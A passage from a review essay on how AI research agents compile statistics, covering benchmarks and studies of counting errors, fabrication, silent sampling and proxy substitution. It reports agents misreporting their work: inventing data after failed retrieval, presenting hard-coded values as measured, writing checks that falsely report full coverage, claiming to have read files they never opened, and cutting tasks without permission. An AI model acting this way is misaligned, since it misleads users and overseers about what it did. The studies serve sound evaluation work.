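Deep Research Bench has 18 "Find Number" tasks, such as finding the total number of Class II medical device recalls by the US Food and Drug Administration. The agent gets credit only if the number is right, a passage from the source supports it, and the source is at least as reliable as the one in the answer key. In the ten "Derive Number" tasks, the agent must combine several sources, for example to work out how many chess masters' accounts chess.com closed in 2024. For the seven "Compile Dataset" tasks, Bosse and colleagues compare the agent's rows with those in the answer key.

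In May 2025, the best agent, which ran on o3, scored 0.51 across the benchmark's eight types of task. Bosse and colleagues guess that a perfect agent would get only about 0.8, because some of the grading is subjective and the answer keys and scoring may contain errors. They think a smart generalist with plenty of time would reach that level. They also warn against comparing scores between types of task, so the scores can't show whether deriving a number is harder than finding one. Only seven of the tasks involve compiling a dataset, so a single one can change the average for that type by up to 0.14.

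According to Bosse and colleagues, the main trap in the number tasks is a credible-looking figure that is out of date or has a slightly different definition. Official statistics contain many such figures because agencies revise their data and publish many similar series.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested chatbots on its own data. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) report in *StatGPT* that general-purpose chatbots often give figures that look reasonable but are wrong. They asked ChatGPT for a table of G7 growth rates from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*, and repeated the request 25 times (Conversable Economist, *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics*, 2026).

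| How the researchers asked | Requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In a new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the publication loaded | 5 | 14% |

Ten requests can't produce a 34% share of perfect tables, so the percentages presumably refer to single values, of which each table has 56. Oddly, ChatGPT did worst when it had the right document. With only five requests in one conversation, it may have misread the document once and repeated the mistake. The test also used an ordinary chatbot, which may do much less searching than a research agent. Still, the task was about as simple as a statistical request can be, with one source, seven countries and eight years.

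Tebrake and colleagues propose a system, StatGPT, in which a language model translates a question into a structured query to a statistical agency's database. The database returns the published figure, so the model doesn't produce any numbers itself. The researchers say this retrieves the exact figure every time. The model could still query the wrong series, such as quarterly growth instead of annual growth, but anyone checking the query could see which series it used. The method works only for figures that an agency has already published in a database, so it can't count court decisions that nobody has compiled.

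Most of the language models tested by the Census and Geodemographics Group of Britain's Market Research Society failed to answer a question about UK statistics accurately, according to Research Live's *Market Research Society Report*.

Agents do better at classifying documents than at finding numbers, but their errors can tend in one direction. *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?*, another IMF study, compared GPT models with economists who had assessed the same staff reports. For 2024, the advanced models matched the economists on 76–81% of yes-or-no questions and 71–75% of ratings. But the models' ratings tended to be higher than the economists' and varied less. An average of the models' ratings would therefore be too high, however many reports it covers.

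### Counting by reading and counting with code

Even if an agent finds every relevant record, it still has to count them. It can keep a tally as it reads the text or write a program to count them.

AGGBench tests the whole job, from finding the evidence to giving a number. Its main measure is relative error, the size of the error divided by the true count. If 20 papers qualify and the agent reports 8, the relative error is 12/20, or 0.6. Zhu and colleagues ran most of their methods on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. The agent design from WideSearch had an average relative error of 1.97, meaning its counts were off by nearly twice the true number, and it retrieved only 4% of the relevant passages.

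A much simpler method, which just gave the model the top-ranked passages from a search, had an average error of 0.53 but retrieved less than 1% of the evidence. Zhu and colleagues' own system retrieved 21% and had a larger error, 0.86. The simple method may have done better by guessing, since more than half of the questions have a true count of five or less and a small guess is usually close. A count can therefore be close to the truth even when the agent has found almost none of the records behind it. When Zhu and colleagues switched their system to Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model, it retrieved 49% of the evidence, but its average error was still 0.73.

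*When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies the counting step separately, using logs of what AI agents had done in simulated homes and software projects. Its questions include how often an agent had taken each kind of action. Counting the matching events in a long log is much like counting the matching rows in a long table, although these logs don't come from web research.

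Counting by reading was accurate when there were few events and less accurate when there were many. On 20 logs short enough to fit in full in the model's input, Qwen3-32B, an open model, gave the right count every time when there were about 14 events, but only 80% of the time when there were about 53. In one 150-step log, it miscounted five of the eight types of action, even though its input included every step.

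Yang and colleagues then had the model write a short specification of what to count, with filters and a range of steps, and had a program do the counting. On 645 questions whose answers they had extracted directly from the logs, this raised accuracy from 82.8% to 93.8%. The comparison slightly understates the difference between counting by model and counting by program, because the earlier system already had a simple automatic counter, which ran only when the question contained certain words. In the software logs, that system correctly answered 97.2% of questions that asked "how many times" and 8.3% of those that asked for the same count with "how often".

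The gain varied a lot with the task. On questions about the histories of software repositories, accuracy rose from 35.2% to 49.0%. On a broader benchmark, where many questions involve no counting, it rose only from 69.8% to 71.1%. On the 645 questions, accuracy was 93.8% with the restricted specification but 86.2% when the model could write any Python program, which is closer to what a commercial agent with a code tool does.

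The most common remaining error was that the model told the program to count the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues examined 148 wrong answers that the program had contributed to and found no case where it had added up incorrectly. In 51 of them, the largest group, the fault was in the specification the model had written for the program. For instance, a filter for "drawer 1" also matched "drawer 10". In about half of these 51 cases, the model's reading of the question was defensible, but the answer key used a different one. When the researchers wrote the specification themselves, the same model and program answered 99.2% of the questions for which the log had the necessary information.

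Someone who has an agent compile court fines should therefore ask it to calculate the count and the average with code, and to show the code. Readers can then see whether a filter leaves out costs orders. If the model miscounts without using code, they have no calculation to check. Code won't add a missing decision or settle whether a costs order is a fine.

### What the scores leave out

OpenRouter designed its runs to compare search engines and gave its models fewer tools than a commercial research agent has. The models saw only excerpts from search results and couldn't open full pages or run code, so OpenRouter expects their scores to be lower than those of complete agents.

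Full pages don't guarantee a better score, however. *Web$hell* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a sister model of Sol, on WideSearch with access to full pages through four interfaces. Its cell score ranged from 66% to 78%. In OpenRouter's runs, the same model reached 83.4% with excerpts from Perplexity and 74.4% with excerpts from Parallel, another search engine. The two studies used different search engines and different settings for how long the model reasons, so we can't tell from these scores how much full pages help. But the same model's score can move by ten points or more depending on how it reaches the web.

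Commercial "deep research" systems are harder to test. Wong and colleagues wanted to include them in 2025, but the systems often returned a long report with several tables rather than the single table that the scoring program needed. The team tested the companies' ordinary chat models with web search instead, and the best of those completed 4.3% of the tables.

Agents may also have seen the answers. The WideSearch questions are public, so a newer model may have learned some of the tables in training, and an agent may find the answer key while searching. Kim and colleagues had to block pages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, because the pages contained the reference answers. OpenRouter warns that memorisation can inflate scores over time, but doesn't mention blocking such pages when it describes its method. Memorisation would also help to explain why agents produce some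 perfect tables and some poor ones. By contrast, Jeong gives out the Korean tables only on request, and Bosse and colleagues published only a sample of their tasks.

Errors in the answer keys lower scores. Of the 148 answers marked wrong that Yang and colleagues examined, 29 were marked wrong only because the reference answer was incorrect, and another 13 because the grader made a mistake. Even rare errors in a key are a problem for large tables. If each cell of a key had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, only 39% of 940-cell keys would be free of errors, and a perfect answer would fail against the rest. Wong and colleagues report that several people who cross-check one another can complete nearly all the tables, which suggests that their keys are more accurate than in this example. Strict matching can also reject a correct answer that is worded differently. When Jeong had a language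 model accept variants, such as two ways of writing the same Korean city, row scores rose by 0.8 to 4.9 points.

None of the table benchmarks calculates a statistic from the finished table. A table's score is only loosely related to the error in a statistic based on it. For example, a wrong venue for one Taylor Swift concert makes the whole table fail but doesn't change the number of concerts.

The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Wong and colleagues dropped easy tasks, so their scores may understate how well agents compile a short list that is already on one website. In other respects, all these tests are easier than real work. The testers chose questions with stable answers, fixed the date or the source, and removed ambiguous prompts. Jeong also dropped the columns on which two lookups disagreed, where a real researcher would most need help. Probably none of these benchmarks would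 have included a question about how many court decisions dealt with invented citations, because the answer depends on what counts as a decision and changes whenever somebody finds another one.

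## Invented records and values in agents' work

An answer key can show that a cell is wrong, but not how the error arose. If an agent's table gives a fine of $4,000 and the key has $5,000, the agent may have misread the ruling, copied the figure from an inaccurate news story, or made it up. To find out which, an auditor has to compare the answer with the trace of the agent's work. The auditor can reread a page that the agent misread, but a made-up fine has no source to check.

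Researchers who have made this comparison agree that agents invent information. The rates they report range from under 1% of claims to most of the papers examined, largely because the researchers count different things.

### Unsupported claims in web research

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) examines failures in whole reports. The team, at the Chinese phone maker OPPO, built a set of 100 research tasks called FINDER and collected about 1,000 reports from agents including Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research, o3 Deep Research and several open-source systems. Language models from five families proposed labels for the failures, and human experts annotated samples and refined the labels. The resulting list, DEFT, has 14 types of failure.

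| Type of failure in DEFT | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Invented content | 18.95% |
| Too little information gathered | 16.30% |
| Shallow analysis | 11.09% |
| Content that departs from the request | 10.73% |
| Misunderstood requirements | 10.55% |
| No cross-check of critical or conflicting facts | 8.72% |
| The other eight types | 23.66% |

The team calls the first type "strategic content fabrication". It covers professional-sounding terms, methods and references with no factual support. The word "strategic" suggests intent, which nobody can determine from a report.

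The 19% is a share of failures, not the share of claims or reports that contain something invented. The team's scores give a rough idea of how often errors occur. For each stage of the work, a system with *E* errors in 100 reports gets a score of 100 × cos(*E*/100 × π/2). By this formula, the published scores correspond to 29 errors per 100 reports at the writing stage for Gemini and 71 for o3. These errors include padding and poor structure as well as inventions, and both products date from 2025.

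Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, checked individual claims instead. They reconstructed the visible research steps of five commercial agents and one open-source agent, then split the text into claims. Language models compared each claim in the final report with the page it cited and, if that page didn't support it, with everything else the agent had retrieved. If another page supported the claim, it counted as cited to the wrong source. If nothing did, it counted as fabricated.

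On the DeepHalluBench test set, the agents fabricated 9.8% (Perplexity) to 15.1% (Grok) of their claims. They attributed another 7% to 21% to the wrong page.

Those rates are probably higher than a typical user would see, since Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 questions because they had given two other agents the most trouble. They also define fabrication broadly. A true statement that the model learned in training counts as fabricated if no retrieved page supports it, and a statement from a page that the product's interface didn't show might count too. The checker was right 95.2% of the time on one standard fact-checking test and 87.3% on another, so its errors could account for a good part of a 10% rate.

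For a compiled dataset, though, the broad definition is more useful. If an agent enters a fine from its training data as something it found during its research, the amount may be correct, but readers have no document to check it against.

Invented records and values can also affect later steps. An agent that makes up a ruling may later search for the appeal in the same case. Zhan and colleagues found that less than 2% of planned steps were based on earlier fabrications. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to other errors occurred in the first third of the research.

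### Questions that have no answer

The most direct test for invention is to remove something the agent needs and see whether it answers anyway. Zhan and colleagues changed a detail, such as a date, in 25 questions so that no answer could satisfy all the conditions, then mixed these with 25 questions that did have answers. Suppose only one court fined a lawyer for a particular fault, and did so in March. Changing "March" to "April" leaves a question with no answer, and the agent should report that.

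| Agent | Answered an altered question anyway | Answered an answerable question correctly | Gave no answer to an answerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 12% | 28% |
| Grok | 92% | 24% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 72% | 28% | 16% |
| Perplexity | 68% | 16% | 52% |
| Qwen | 28% | 0% | 48% |
| Salesforce (open source) | 20% | 0% | 80% |

The last column is calculated from the published totals. It may be off by one or two questions (four percentage points each), because each agent had two attempts and Zhan and colleagues counted a question as correct if either succeeded.

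Salesforce's agent looks best in the first column only because it declined four-fifths of all the questions, whether or not they had an answer. Gemini declined about seven questions, all of them answerable. Only the OpenAI and Qwen agents declined the altered questions more often than the answerable ones. So a report from one of these agents that it found nothing is weak evidence that nothing exists.

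The answerable questions were very difficult, and an agent that can't find an answer should say that it can't. The first column is more worrying for anyone compiling data. In a table of court decisions, most fines appear in some document but a few don't appear anywhere, and an agent that always answers will enter a figure for those too.

### What happened when a download failed

Agents in ordinary use have invented data when inputs went missing by accident. In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalogued 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group had built for climate and earth-science data. Most blatantly, agents that couldn't download a climate model's output filled the variables with random numbers and named them as if they held the real data. In one run, an agent tried every route to an online archive and ended at a payment page that only a human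 could get past. It then invented the missing data, and nobody noticed until someone read the final answer.

In a literature review, an agent cited 21 DOIs, the permanent codes that identify publications. Seven had appeared in no search result the agent had seen. Those publications may still exist, since a model can remember a real DOI, but some of the codes were garbled in a way that Kuznetsov and colleagues recognised as typical of text recalled from training.

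Another system described an inland city as "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline", although its data included no such distance. The figure was roughly right, so an auditor looking for odd values would have no reason to question it, and nothing in the answer distinguished it from the numbers that came from data. During early development, the group also found invented lookup tables that cited real datasets, so checking that the datasets exist would not expose the tables as invented.

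Sometimes an agent's error began with a faulty tool. After a software update broke one system's literature search, the system recorded each crash as "no relevant documents found" and answered without the literature. In a table of court fines, the same fault would list a court as having imposed no fines when its website was down.

Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against inferring rates from the catalogue, since it contains only incidents that somebody noticed and wrote down. But it records the order of events, which the reports examined by OPPO's team don't always show. In several incidents, a retrieval failed and the agent then produced invented data or an ungrounded answer.

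The group has since changed its systems. One program now stops any run that uses random numbers as results, and another compares every DOI with the sources the agent retrieved. A tool that can't reach its data must return an explicit failure that identifies what is missing. The random-number rule has caught real cases, but the researchers don't measure how much the changes reduced invention overall.

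### Confident wrong answers

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested whether a model's stated confidence reveals which values it guessed, using 41 questions about a folder of synthetic finance and insurance documents. Six models answered each question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder. Accuracy was 83–89% with only the relevant documents and 68–81% with the full folder.

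With the full folder, no model declined to answer. Of the 167 wrong answers that came with a confidence score, 120 (72%) had a score of 80 or more out of 100. Sánchez then audited the grading and found that the program had marked some correct answers wrong, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Provisional regrading lowered the share of wrong answers with high confidence scores to about half.

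Not all of these errors are inventions. The documents contained the evidence, and the test doesn't show whether a model failed to find it, misread it or guessed. A user who checked only the low-confidence cells would still miss many errors.

Sánchez also describes an error that Anthropic's Fable 5 made while helping to write the paper. The model produced accurate tables of the experiment's results but also made three unfounded statements about the study, including that it had not tested multi-step questions. Sánchez noticed inconsistencies and checked the files, and the model then replied that the tables were real but that it had fabricated the statements.

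This is a single case, but it shows a gap in a common way of checking agents' work. If an auditor opens ten rulings and finds ten correct fines, that is evidence that the agent recorded fines accurately. The agent's note on how it searched and which decisions it excluded could still be made up, and the auditor would have to compare it with the trace to find out.

### Agents that run experiments

Some agents run computer experiments and write papers about them. They generate data with code instead of collecting it from web pages, so their error rates don't apply to compiled statistics. But their work is easier to audit, because an auditor can use the code, logs and output files to trace each number to its source or find that it has none.

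In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent to check 6,978 numerical results and figure labels in 144 AI-generated papers. The agent read the code behind each claim and reran it where necessary. It verified 50.0% of the claims, couldn't settle 28.8%, and classed 21.2% as fabricated. In a sample of 30 papers, human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 claims the agent had classed as fabricated. Nobody looked for fabrications the agent had missed, so the true rate may be higher.

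Chen and colleagues count any mismatch between a paper and its code as a fabrication, including a wrong formula or a bug. According to their breakdown of reasons, in about 590 of the 1,479 cases the agent had used mock data in place of a real dataset, or fixed or simulated values in place of part of the experiment. These cases, about 8% of all claims, are the closest to a fabricated record in a compiled table. In one conference submission, the script set a success rate of 0.85 and added random variation, and the paper reported 85.5 ± 4.5% as a measured rate.

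The share of fabricated claims ranged from 53.6% in the worst source of papers to 0.4% for FARS, an automated research system from the company Analemma. *FARS* (2026), the report on that system, gives higher rates of integrity problems, which depend heavily on the definition used. Its reviewers, who could also see the code and logs, described at least one integrity failure in 44.0% of 282 reviews but recorded a formal violation in only 16.7%. The most common failures were flaws in experimental design, which can make a result worthless even when no numbers are invented.

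In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three agents the same 13 topics and brief guidelines. Each agent wrote 39 papers, and two of the researchers examined every paper and its files.

| Agent and model | Papers with results that don't match the files | Papers with invented references |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 5% | 8% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 31% | 36% |
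| Kimi Code, K2.5 | 77% | 72% |

Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking is out of date. The size of the gap between them still matters because the agents had the same assignments. Codex mostly wrote modest empirical studies, many labelled as pilots, and its main weakness was experiments too small to show much. Kimi Code usually proposed an ambitious new method but spent the least time, about 4 hours per paper, compared with 7 for Codex and 13 for Claude Code. Codex's narrower aims may have left it with fewer missing results to fill in.

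Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Into the Unknown*. Scientists who work or have worked at US national laboratories proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers, most of them their own. Nine agents attempted each follow-up, and an AI judge checked the 135 resulting papers against the agents' code and logs. It failed 114 of them on integrity. In 90 of those, the paper didn't match the code; in 85, the numbers contradicted the recorded evidence; and in 68, the agent claimed work it hadn't done. Only two contained hard-coded results that the agent presented as computed.

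A paper failed if it broke a single integrity criterion. Requiring only 90% of the criteria would have changed the results little, since 104 papers would still have failed. GPT-6 Astra had 11 of its 15 papers pass, GPT-5.6 Sol had 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 4. The other six agents had none.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

A number that contradicts the evidence may come from the wrong place in the agent's files rather than being made up. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions to *Into the Unknown*. About four in five of the numbers without proper support did exist in the agent's files, but they belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. In one paper, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

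Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a different AI judge regrade 30 of the submissions, and it passed twice as many of them as the original judge had. The figure of 114 failures therefore depends partly on which judge graded the work.

The same mix-up can easily happen in a table of court decisions. Suppose an agent reads two rulings, one with a fine of $5,000 and one with a warning, and puts the $5,000 in the wrong row. Both rulings exist and the amount appears in the trace, so an auditor who only searched the trace for "5,000" would accept the cell. In the experiments, a test of that kind accepted 87–95% of the misplaced numbers. The auditor has to confirm that the amount belongs to that case.

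Lee and colleagues describe an agent whose check for missing work overlooked experiments it had failed to schedule. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four off its schedule. It then wrote a program that checked for missing runs against that schedule, and the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete. An agent that compiles court decisions could make the same mistake by checking its table against the list of cases it had already found. The check would report full coverage no matter how many decisions were missing from the list.

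The effect of invented values on a statistic depends on the real values they replace. Suppose an agent can't find the fine in 40 of 400 decisions and enters invented amounts that average $5,000, when the real fines in those 40 decisions average $1,000. The mean fine across all 400 decisions is then $400 too high (40/400 × $4,000). If the agent had left the 40 cells blank, the mean would still have been biased, but readers could have seen how many fines were missing.

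### Why agents invent values

Failed retrieval is the best-supported cause of invented data. OPPO's team found that poor information gathering and invented content tended to occur together. In the incidents Kuznetsov and colleagues logged, the retrieval failure came first. Chen and colleagues found that 65% of the cases they classed as data fabrication involved mock data in place of a real dataset, often because the agent couldn't find the data. The agent in the DeepSearchQA example also approximated freight tonnages after failing to find them.

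These studies used different methods and their findings agree, but none of them made retrieval fail at random and compared the results. A failed search also doesn't always lead to invention. When Salesforce's agent had made no earlier unsupported claims, it tended to decline the question, whereas the commercial agents often made up a final answer. Failed retrieval can't explain the misplaced numbers either, since the agents had those in their files. In 86% of the 206 cases where Chen and colleagues found a false result, the result contradicted logs or output that the agent had already saved.

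The answer format might add to the problem. A table with a column for the fine encourages an agent to enter a number in every row. Sánchez required an answer to every question, even from a model that had used up its search budget. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 44% of the answers it gave after running out of budget and in 88% of the others. But models probably ran out of budget on the harder questions, and no version of the test had a "not found" option for comparison. A rigid format can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini answered every altered question in DeepHalluBench even though the agents could decline. Still, allowing "not found" takes the user almost no effort and gives an honest agent a way to report missing data.

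When agents check their own work poorly, invented records and values go uncorrected. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 traces and found that in 58 the agent had treated a limited check as proof of something broader or accepted a result despite evidence against it. In 34 it noticed a shortfall but worded the paper to avoid it or settled for less. In 21 it reduced the task without permission, which can also happen with samples and measures in compiled data. More time doesn't seem to help by itself, since they found no link between how long a given agent worked and how well its papers did on integrity.

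Training that rewards complete answers is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is the weakest. If a scoring rule gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so guessing never scores worse than leaving a blank. If a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing scores better on average only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% for a penalty of one point. WideSearch's score for complete tables has no such penalty, because a table fails if it has even one blank or one wrong cell.

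A model trained under a rule like that would learn to fill gaps, but a benchmark's scoring rule isn't a company's training method, and none of these studies trained the same model under two rules to compare them. The wide differences between agents on identical tasks could come from training, general ability or the software around the model. Chen and colleagues suggest penalising fabrication during training, which would directly test the idea, but they haven't tried it.

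## Undisclosed sampling and substituted measures

A research agent can give a wrong answer without inventing any numbers. It may present part of the data as the whole (silent sampling) or present a quantity that is easier to obtain as the one requested (proxy substitution). Opening the cited pages may not reveal either error, because every number can come from a real source.

Researchers have measured silent sampling in collections of files, but hardly at all on the open web. The evidence on proxy substitution is mostly single cases, and nobody has measured how often it happens in compiled statistics.

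### How an agent ends up with part of the data

An agent may read only the first results. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested shopping agents in simulated online shops, including one with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best match for the user's request in 90% of runs when the shop didn't favour any products, but it failed in all 50 runs when the shop promoted other products, each time after stopping on page 1. Agents often stated that they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs, so the agent's own view of whether it had looked far enough would not have helped.

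Li and colleagues point out that stopping after a few acceptable options is reasonable if the first results are an unbiased sample. Search results for court decisions probably aren't, so stopping early can cause the coverage bias described earlier.

Documents can also reach the model incomplete. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce machine learning papers. Its AI auditor has a file reader that returns up to 40,000 characters by default, or roughly 6,500 words, and a file list that stops at 200 entries. The tools flag both cuts, so the auditor can request more. Without a flag, a model may treat the first part of a document as the whole. Judges often put the penalty at the end of a ruling, so a cut-off ruling could look like one without a fine.

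An agent's partial word count once determined the length limit in an AI benchmark. The benchmark tests how well models investigate a set of logs by comparing their reports with one by human investigators. To choose the limit, the researchers asked an agent to count the words of prose in the human report. The agent counted only to the end of a section called "Key Facts" and reported about 2,500 words, so the researchers limited the models to 2,500–3,000. The relevant prose was about 5,000 words long. The researchers later realised that the limit might be too short and tried 5,000, which raised scores by about 3 percentage points on average and by 6 for GPT-6 Astra.

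The researchers don't know why the agent stopped where it did, and one anecdote can't show how often agents miscount. But the task was simple, the answer was off by a factor of two, and 2,500 words is a plausible length for a report.

Agents also stop when they reach their action limit, regardless of the evidence they have. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents a source that kept failing and told them how many actions they had. They typically answered on the last action allowed, whether the limit was eight or sixteen. With the higher limit, they made about twice as many calls to the failing source but succeeded no more often.

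Allowing an agent more actions doesn't help if it stops before using them. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which has agents act as advocates for patients, 71% of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished before completing the required work. Only 21% reached the limit on actions. The agents tested in DeepSearchQA also often stopped early.

### Reading a few documents and filtering the rest

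An agent can save time by reading a small sample and writing a program to sort the rest. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) studied this with ten collections of 4,676 to 290,956 documents from law, medicine, programming and fact-checking. The agent had to find every document that met a condition, such as medical papers reporting a certain drug reaction. About 5% of the documents qualified.

The task for the largest collection was to find every statement that its accompanying passage contradicted. GPT-6.1 Sol printed 295 documents and wrote rules that matched clues such as negations, numbers and dates. It ran these on the whole collection, checked some of the matches and refined the rules over several rounds. Of the 3,260 documents it returned, 2,057 were correct. About 11,600 documents in the collection qualified, so its recall was only 18%. Almost 99% of the collection never appeared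 in anything the model read.

The agent could truthfully say that it had searched all 290,956 documents, since its program did process them. A user would probably take that to mean the model had judged each one.

The models were good at judging documents that they did read. When Zhang and colleagues gave them 100 documents per task, half of them relevant, average F1 was 93–94%. On half-size versions of the full collections, the results were much worse:

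| System | Precision | Recall | Cost of all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.9% | 62.8% | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0% | 69.6% | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9% | 81.9% | $317 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading every document | 43.5% | 80.8% | $29 |

Recall also fell for the two OpenAI agents as the collections grew, from 80–84% on a tenth of the documents to 48–53% on all of them. An agent that works well on a small trial may therefore miss about half the records on the full collection.

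Claude Opus 5.5 usually split the documents among copies of a smaller model, which explains its higher recall and cost. But it also sometimes relied on samples. In the task about contradictions, the copies marked 5,161 documents as "uncertain". Opus inspected 30 of them and then included all 5,161 in its answer, which had a precision of 55%.

GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, found about as many relevant documents as Opus 5.5 because the researchers' program made it read everything, and it did so at less than a tenth of the cost. It also returned more false matches, which a user would have to remove.

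In 184 of 200 runs, the OpenAI agents didn't acknowledge in their final message to the user that the search was incomplete. In 72 of 100 runs, Opus 5.5 acknowledged that its results might be incomplete, and in 27 more it mentioned some other limitation.

### Smaller datasets and swapped components

Agents that run experiments take similar shortcuts. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 attempts by AI systems to reproduce machine learning studies. It looked for cases where the code ran and produced plausible numbers, but the agent had changed the experiment. Only 13 of the 30 attempts were free of such problems.

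| Problem | Runs (out of 30) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | The agent tested one of three required configurations and skipped the comparison with other methods |
| Undisclosed change of procedure | 6 | A download failed, so the agent trained a model from scratch instead of starting from the pretrained one |
| Core method replaced | 5 | A text generator failed to compile, so the agent looked up exact matches instead |
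| Scale too small for the claim | 4 | In a small run, a simpler model beat the one that the original study had found better |
| Right values under the wrong labels | 2 | A results file used non-standard names for correct scores |

Some runs had more than one problem. In the most striking case, an agent replaced the text generator with a lookup that matched the expected scores without any training. Anyone who compared only the scores would have concluded that the reproduction had worked.

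The 16 incomplete experiments are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues define the category as stopping early while claiming full validation, but elsewhere they describe it as halting when computing resources run out. If an agent halts and reports that it did, it isn't hiding anything. The six undisclosed changes of procedure are the clearest evidence, but they come from a sample of only 30. That 20% rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 37%, and it generalizes only to experiments like these.

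To prevent such changes, the researchers listed each study's requirements in advance, including a minimum dataset size, and had their system check the work against them. Removing the check on the final numbers lowered the system's average score of 44.2 by only 0.7 points, while removing the check on whether the procedure matched the study's logic lowered it by 5.5. Someone who asks an agent for court fines could likewise specify a minimum number of decisions and forbid changes to the definition. If a court's website then blocked the agent after 100 pages, the written rules would forbid it from treating those pages as the full set.

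### False claims of full coverage

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents disclose that they read only part of the material. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as checking 240 mathematical proofs or a payment company's code. All the files fitted into the models' input, and the prompt asked the agent to report the scope of its review. A program compared the agent's log with the list of files and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

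The agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). They claimed to have read everything in 53% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in another 28%, and disclosed it in only 20%. So in more than half of all runs, the agents gave a misleading account of what they had read.

| Agent and task | Files opened | What the agent told the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, 240 proofs | 1 | It had read all 240 in full |
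| GPT-5.6 Terra, 221 code files | 136 | It had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" |
| Claude Opus 5, 240 proofs | 87 | It had read 74 line by line, and the main gap was 113 unread proofs in one folder |

GPT-5.6 Terra's statement was true, but most readers would assume from it that the agent had read all 221 files. A program can compile files without passing their contents to the model.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that disclosed a gap in their review missed even more, 77%, but the disclosure let users know not to rely on the review as complete.

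Requiring agents to share the work with helper agents led them to open more files. But when a review was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of the final reports were misleading, depending on the model.

These rates are for demanding file reviews, which the researchers made large and complicated partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An agent that compiles statistics from the web has no fixed list of files to open, so nobody can calculate the same rate for it. The results still show that asking an agent to describe its coverage isn't enough, because these prompts already asked for that. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) also compares agents' statements with their logs, using instructions such as "read each file individually".

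### The smartphone shares in OpenAI's sample report

In February 2025, OpenAI's product page for deep research included a sample report with a table of smartphone adoption by country. In *The Deep Research problem*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans checked one number in the table. It listed Japan's smartphones as 69% Apple iOS and 31% Android, citing the websites Statcounter and Statista.

| Source | What it measures | iOS share in Japan |
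|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sample report | "Adoption", not defined further | 69% |
| Statcounter | Web traffic | Not 69% for more than a year |
| Kantar, cited through Statista | Unclear | 36% |
| Survey by a Japanese regulator | Phones in use | 47% |

Statcounter measures web traffic, and Evans explains that this overstates the iPhone's share of phones, because expensive phones get more use and iPhones tend to be expensive. Statista republishes other companies' data, in this case from the research firm Kantar. Kantar's figures moved by up to 20 percentage points from month to month. People don't replace their phones that quickly, so Evans wasn't sure what the figures tracked.

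If the user wanted the share of phones in use, the regulator's survey is the closest match, and OpenAI's figure was 22 points too high. It was 33 points above the Kantar figure that its own citation led to. The problem was partly the request, because "adoption" could mean phones sold, phones in use, share of usage or share of spending on apps. Web traffic would be a reasonable measure of usage, but it is only a proxy for the number of phones.

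Evans couldn't find the 69% in either source's current data, so the wrong measure doesn't fully explain it. The number may have been an old Statcounter figure, or the model may have got it wrong. A reader who noticed only that Statcounter measures traffic would have missed this second error.

Evans checked one cell of one table, and OpenAI has since replaced the product several times, so the case can't show how often such errors happen today. Checking even one figure takes a lot of work. Evans had to find out what each source measured, trace Statista's figure back to Kantar and then look for a better source.

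### Answers to a nearby question

When the requested figure doesn't exist, an agent may give the nearest one that does. UBC School of Population and Public Health's *AI-Assisted Literature Work*, a set of teaching materials, describes a test of this. The instructor gave 25 AI systems a paper that used simulations to compare statistical methods, some of which combine several machine learning models, called a library of learners. The instructor asked for one method's bias with a library of two learners, but the paper had tested only libraries of one, three and four.

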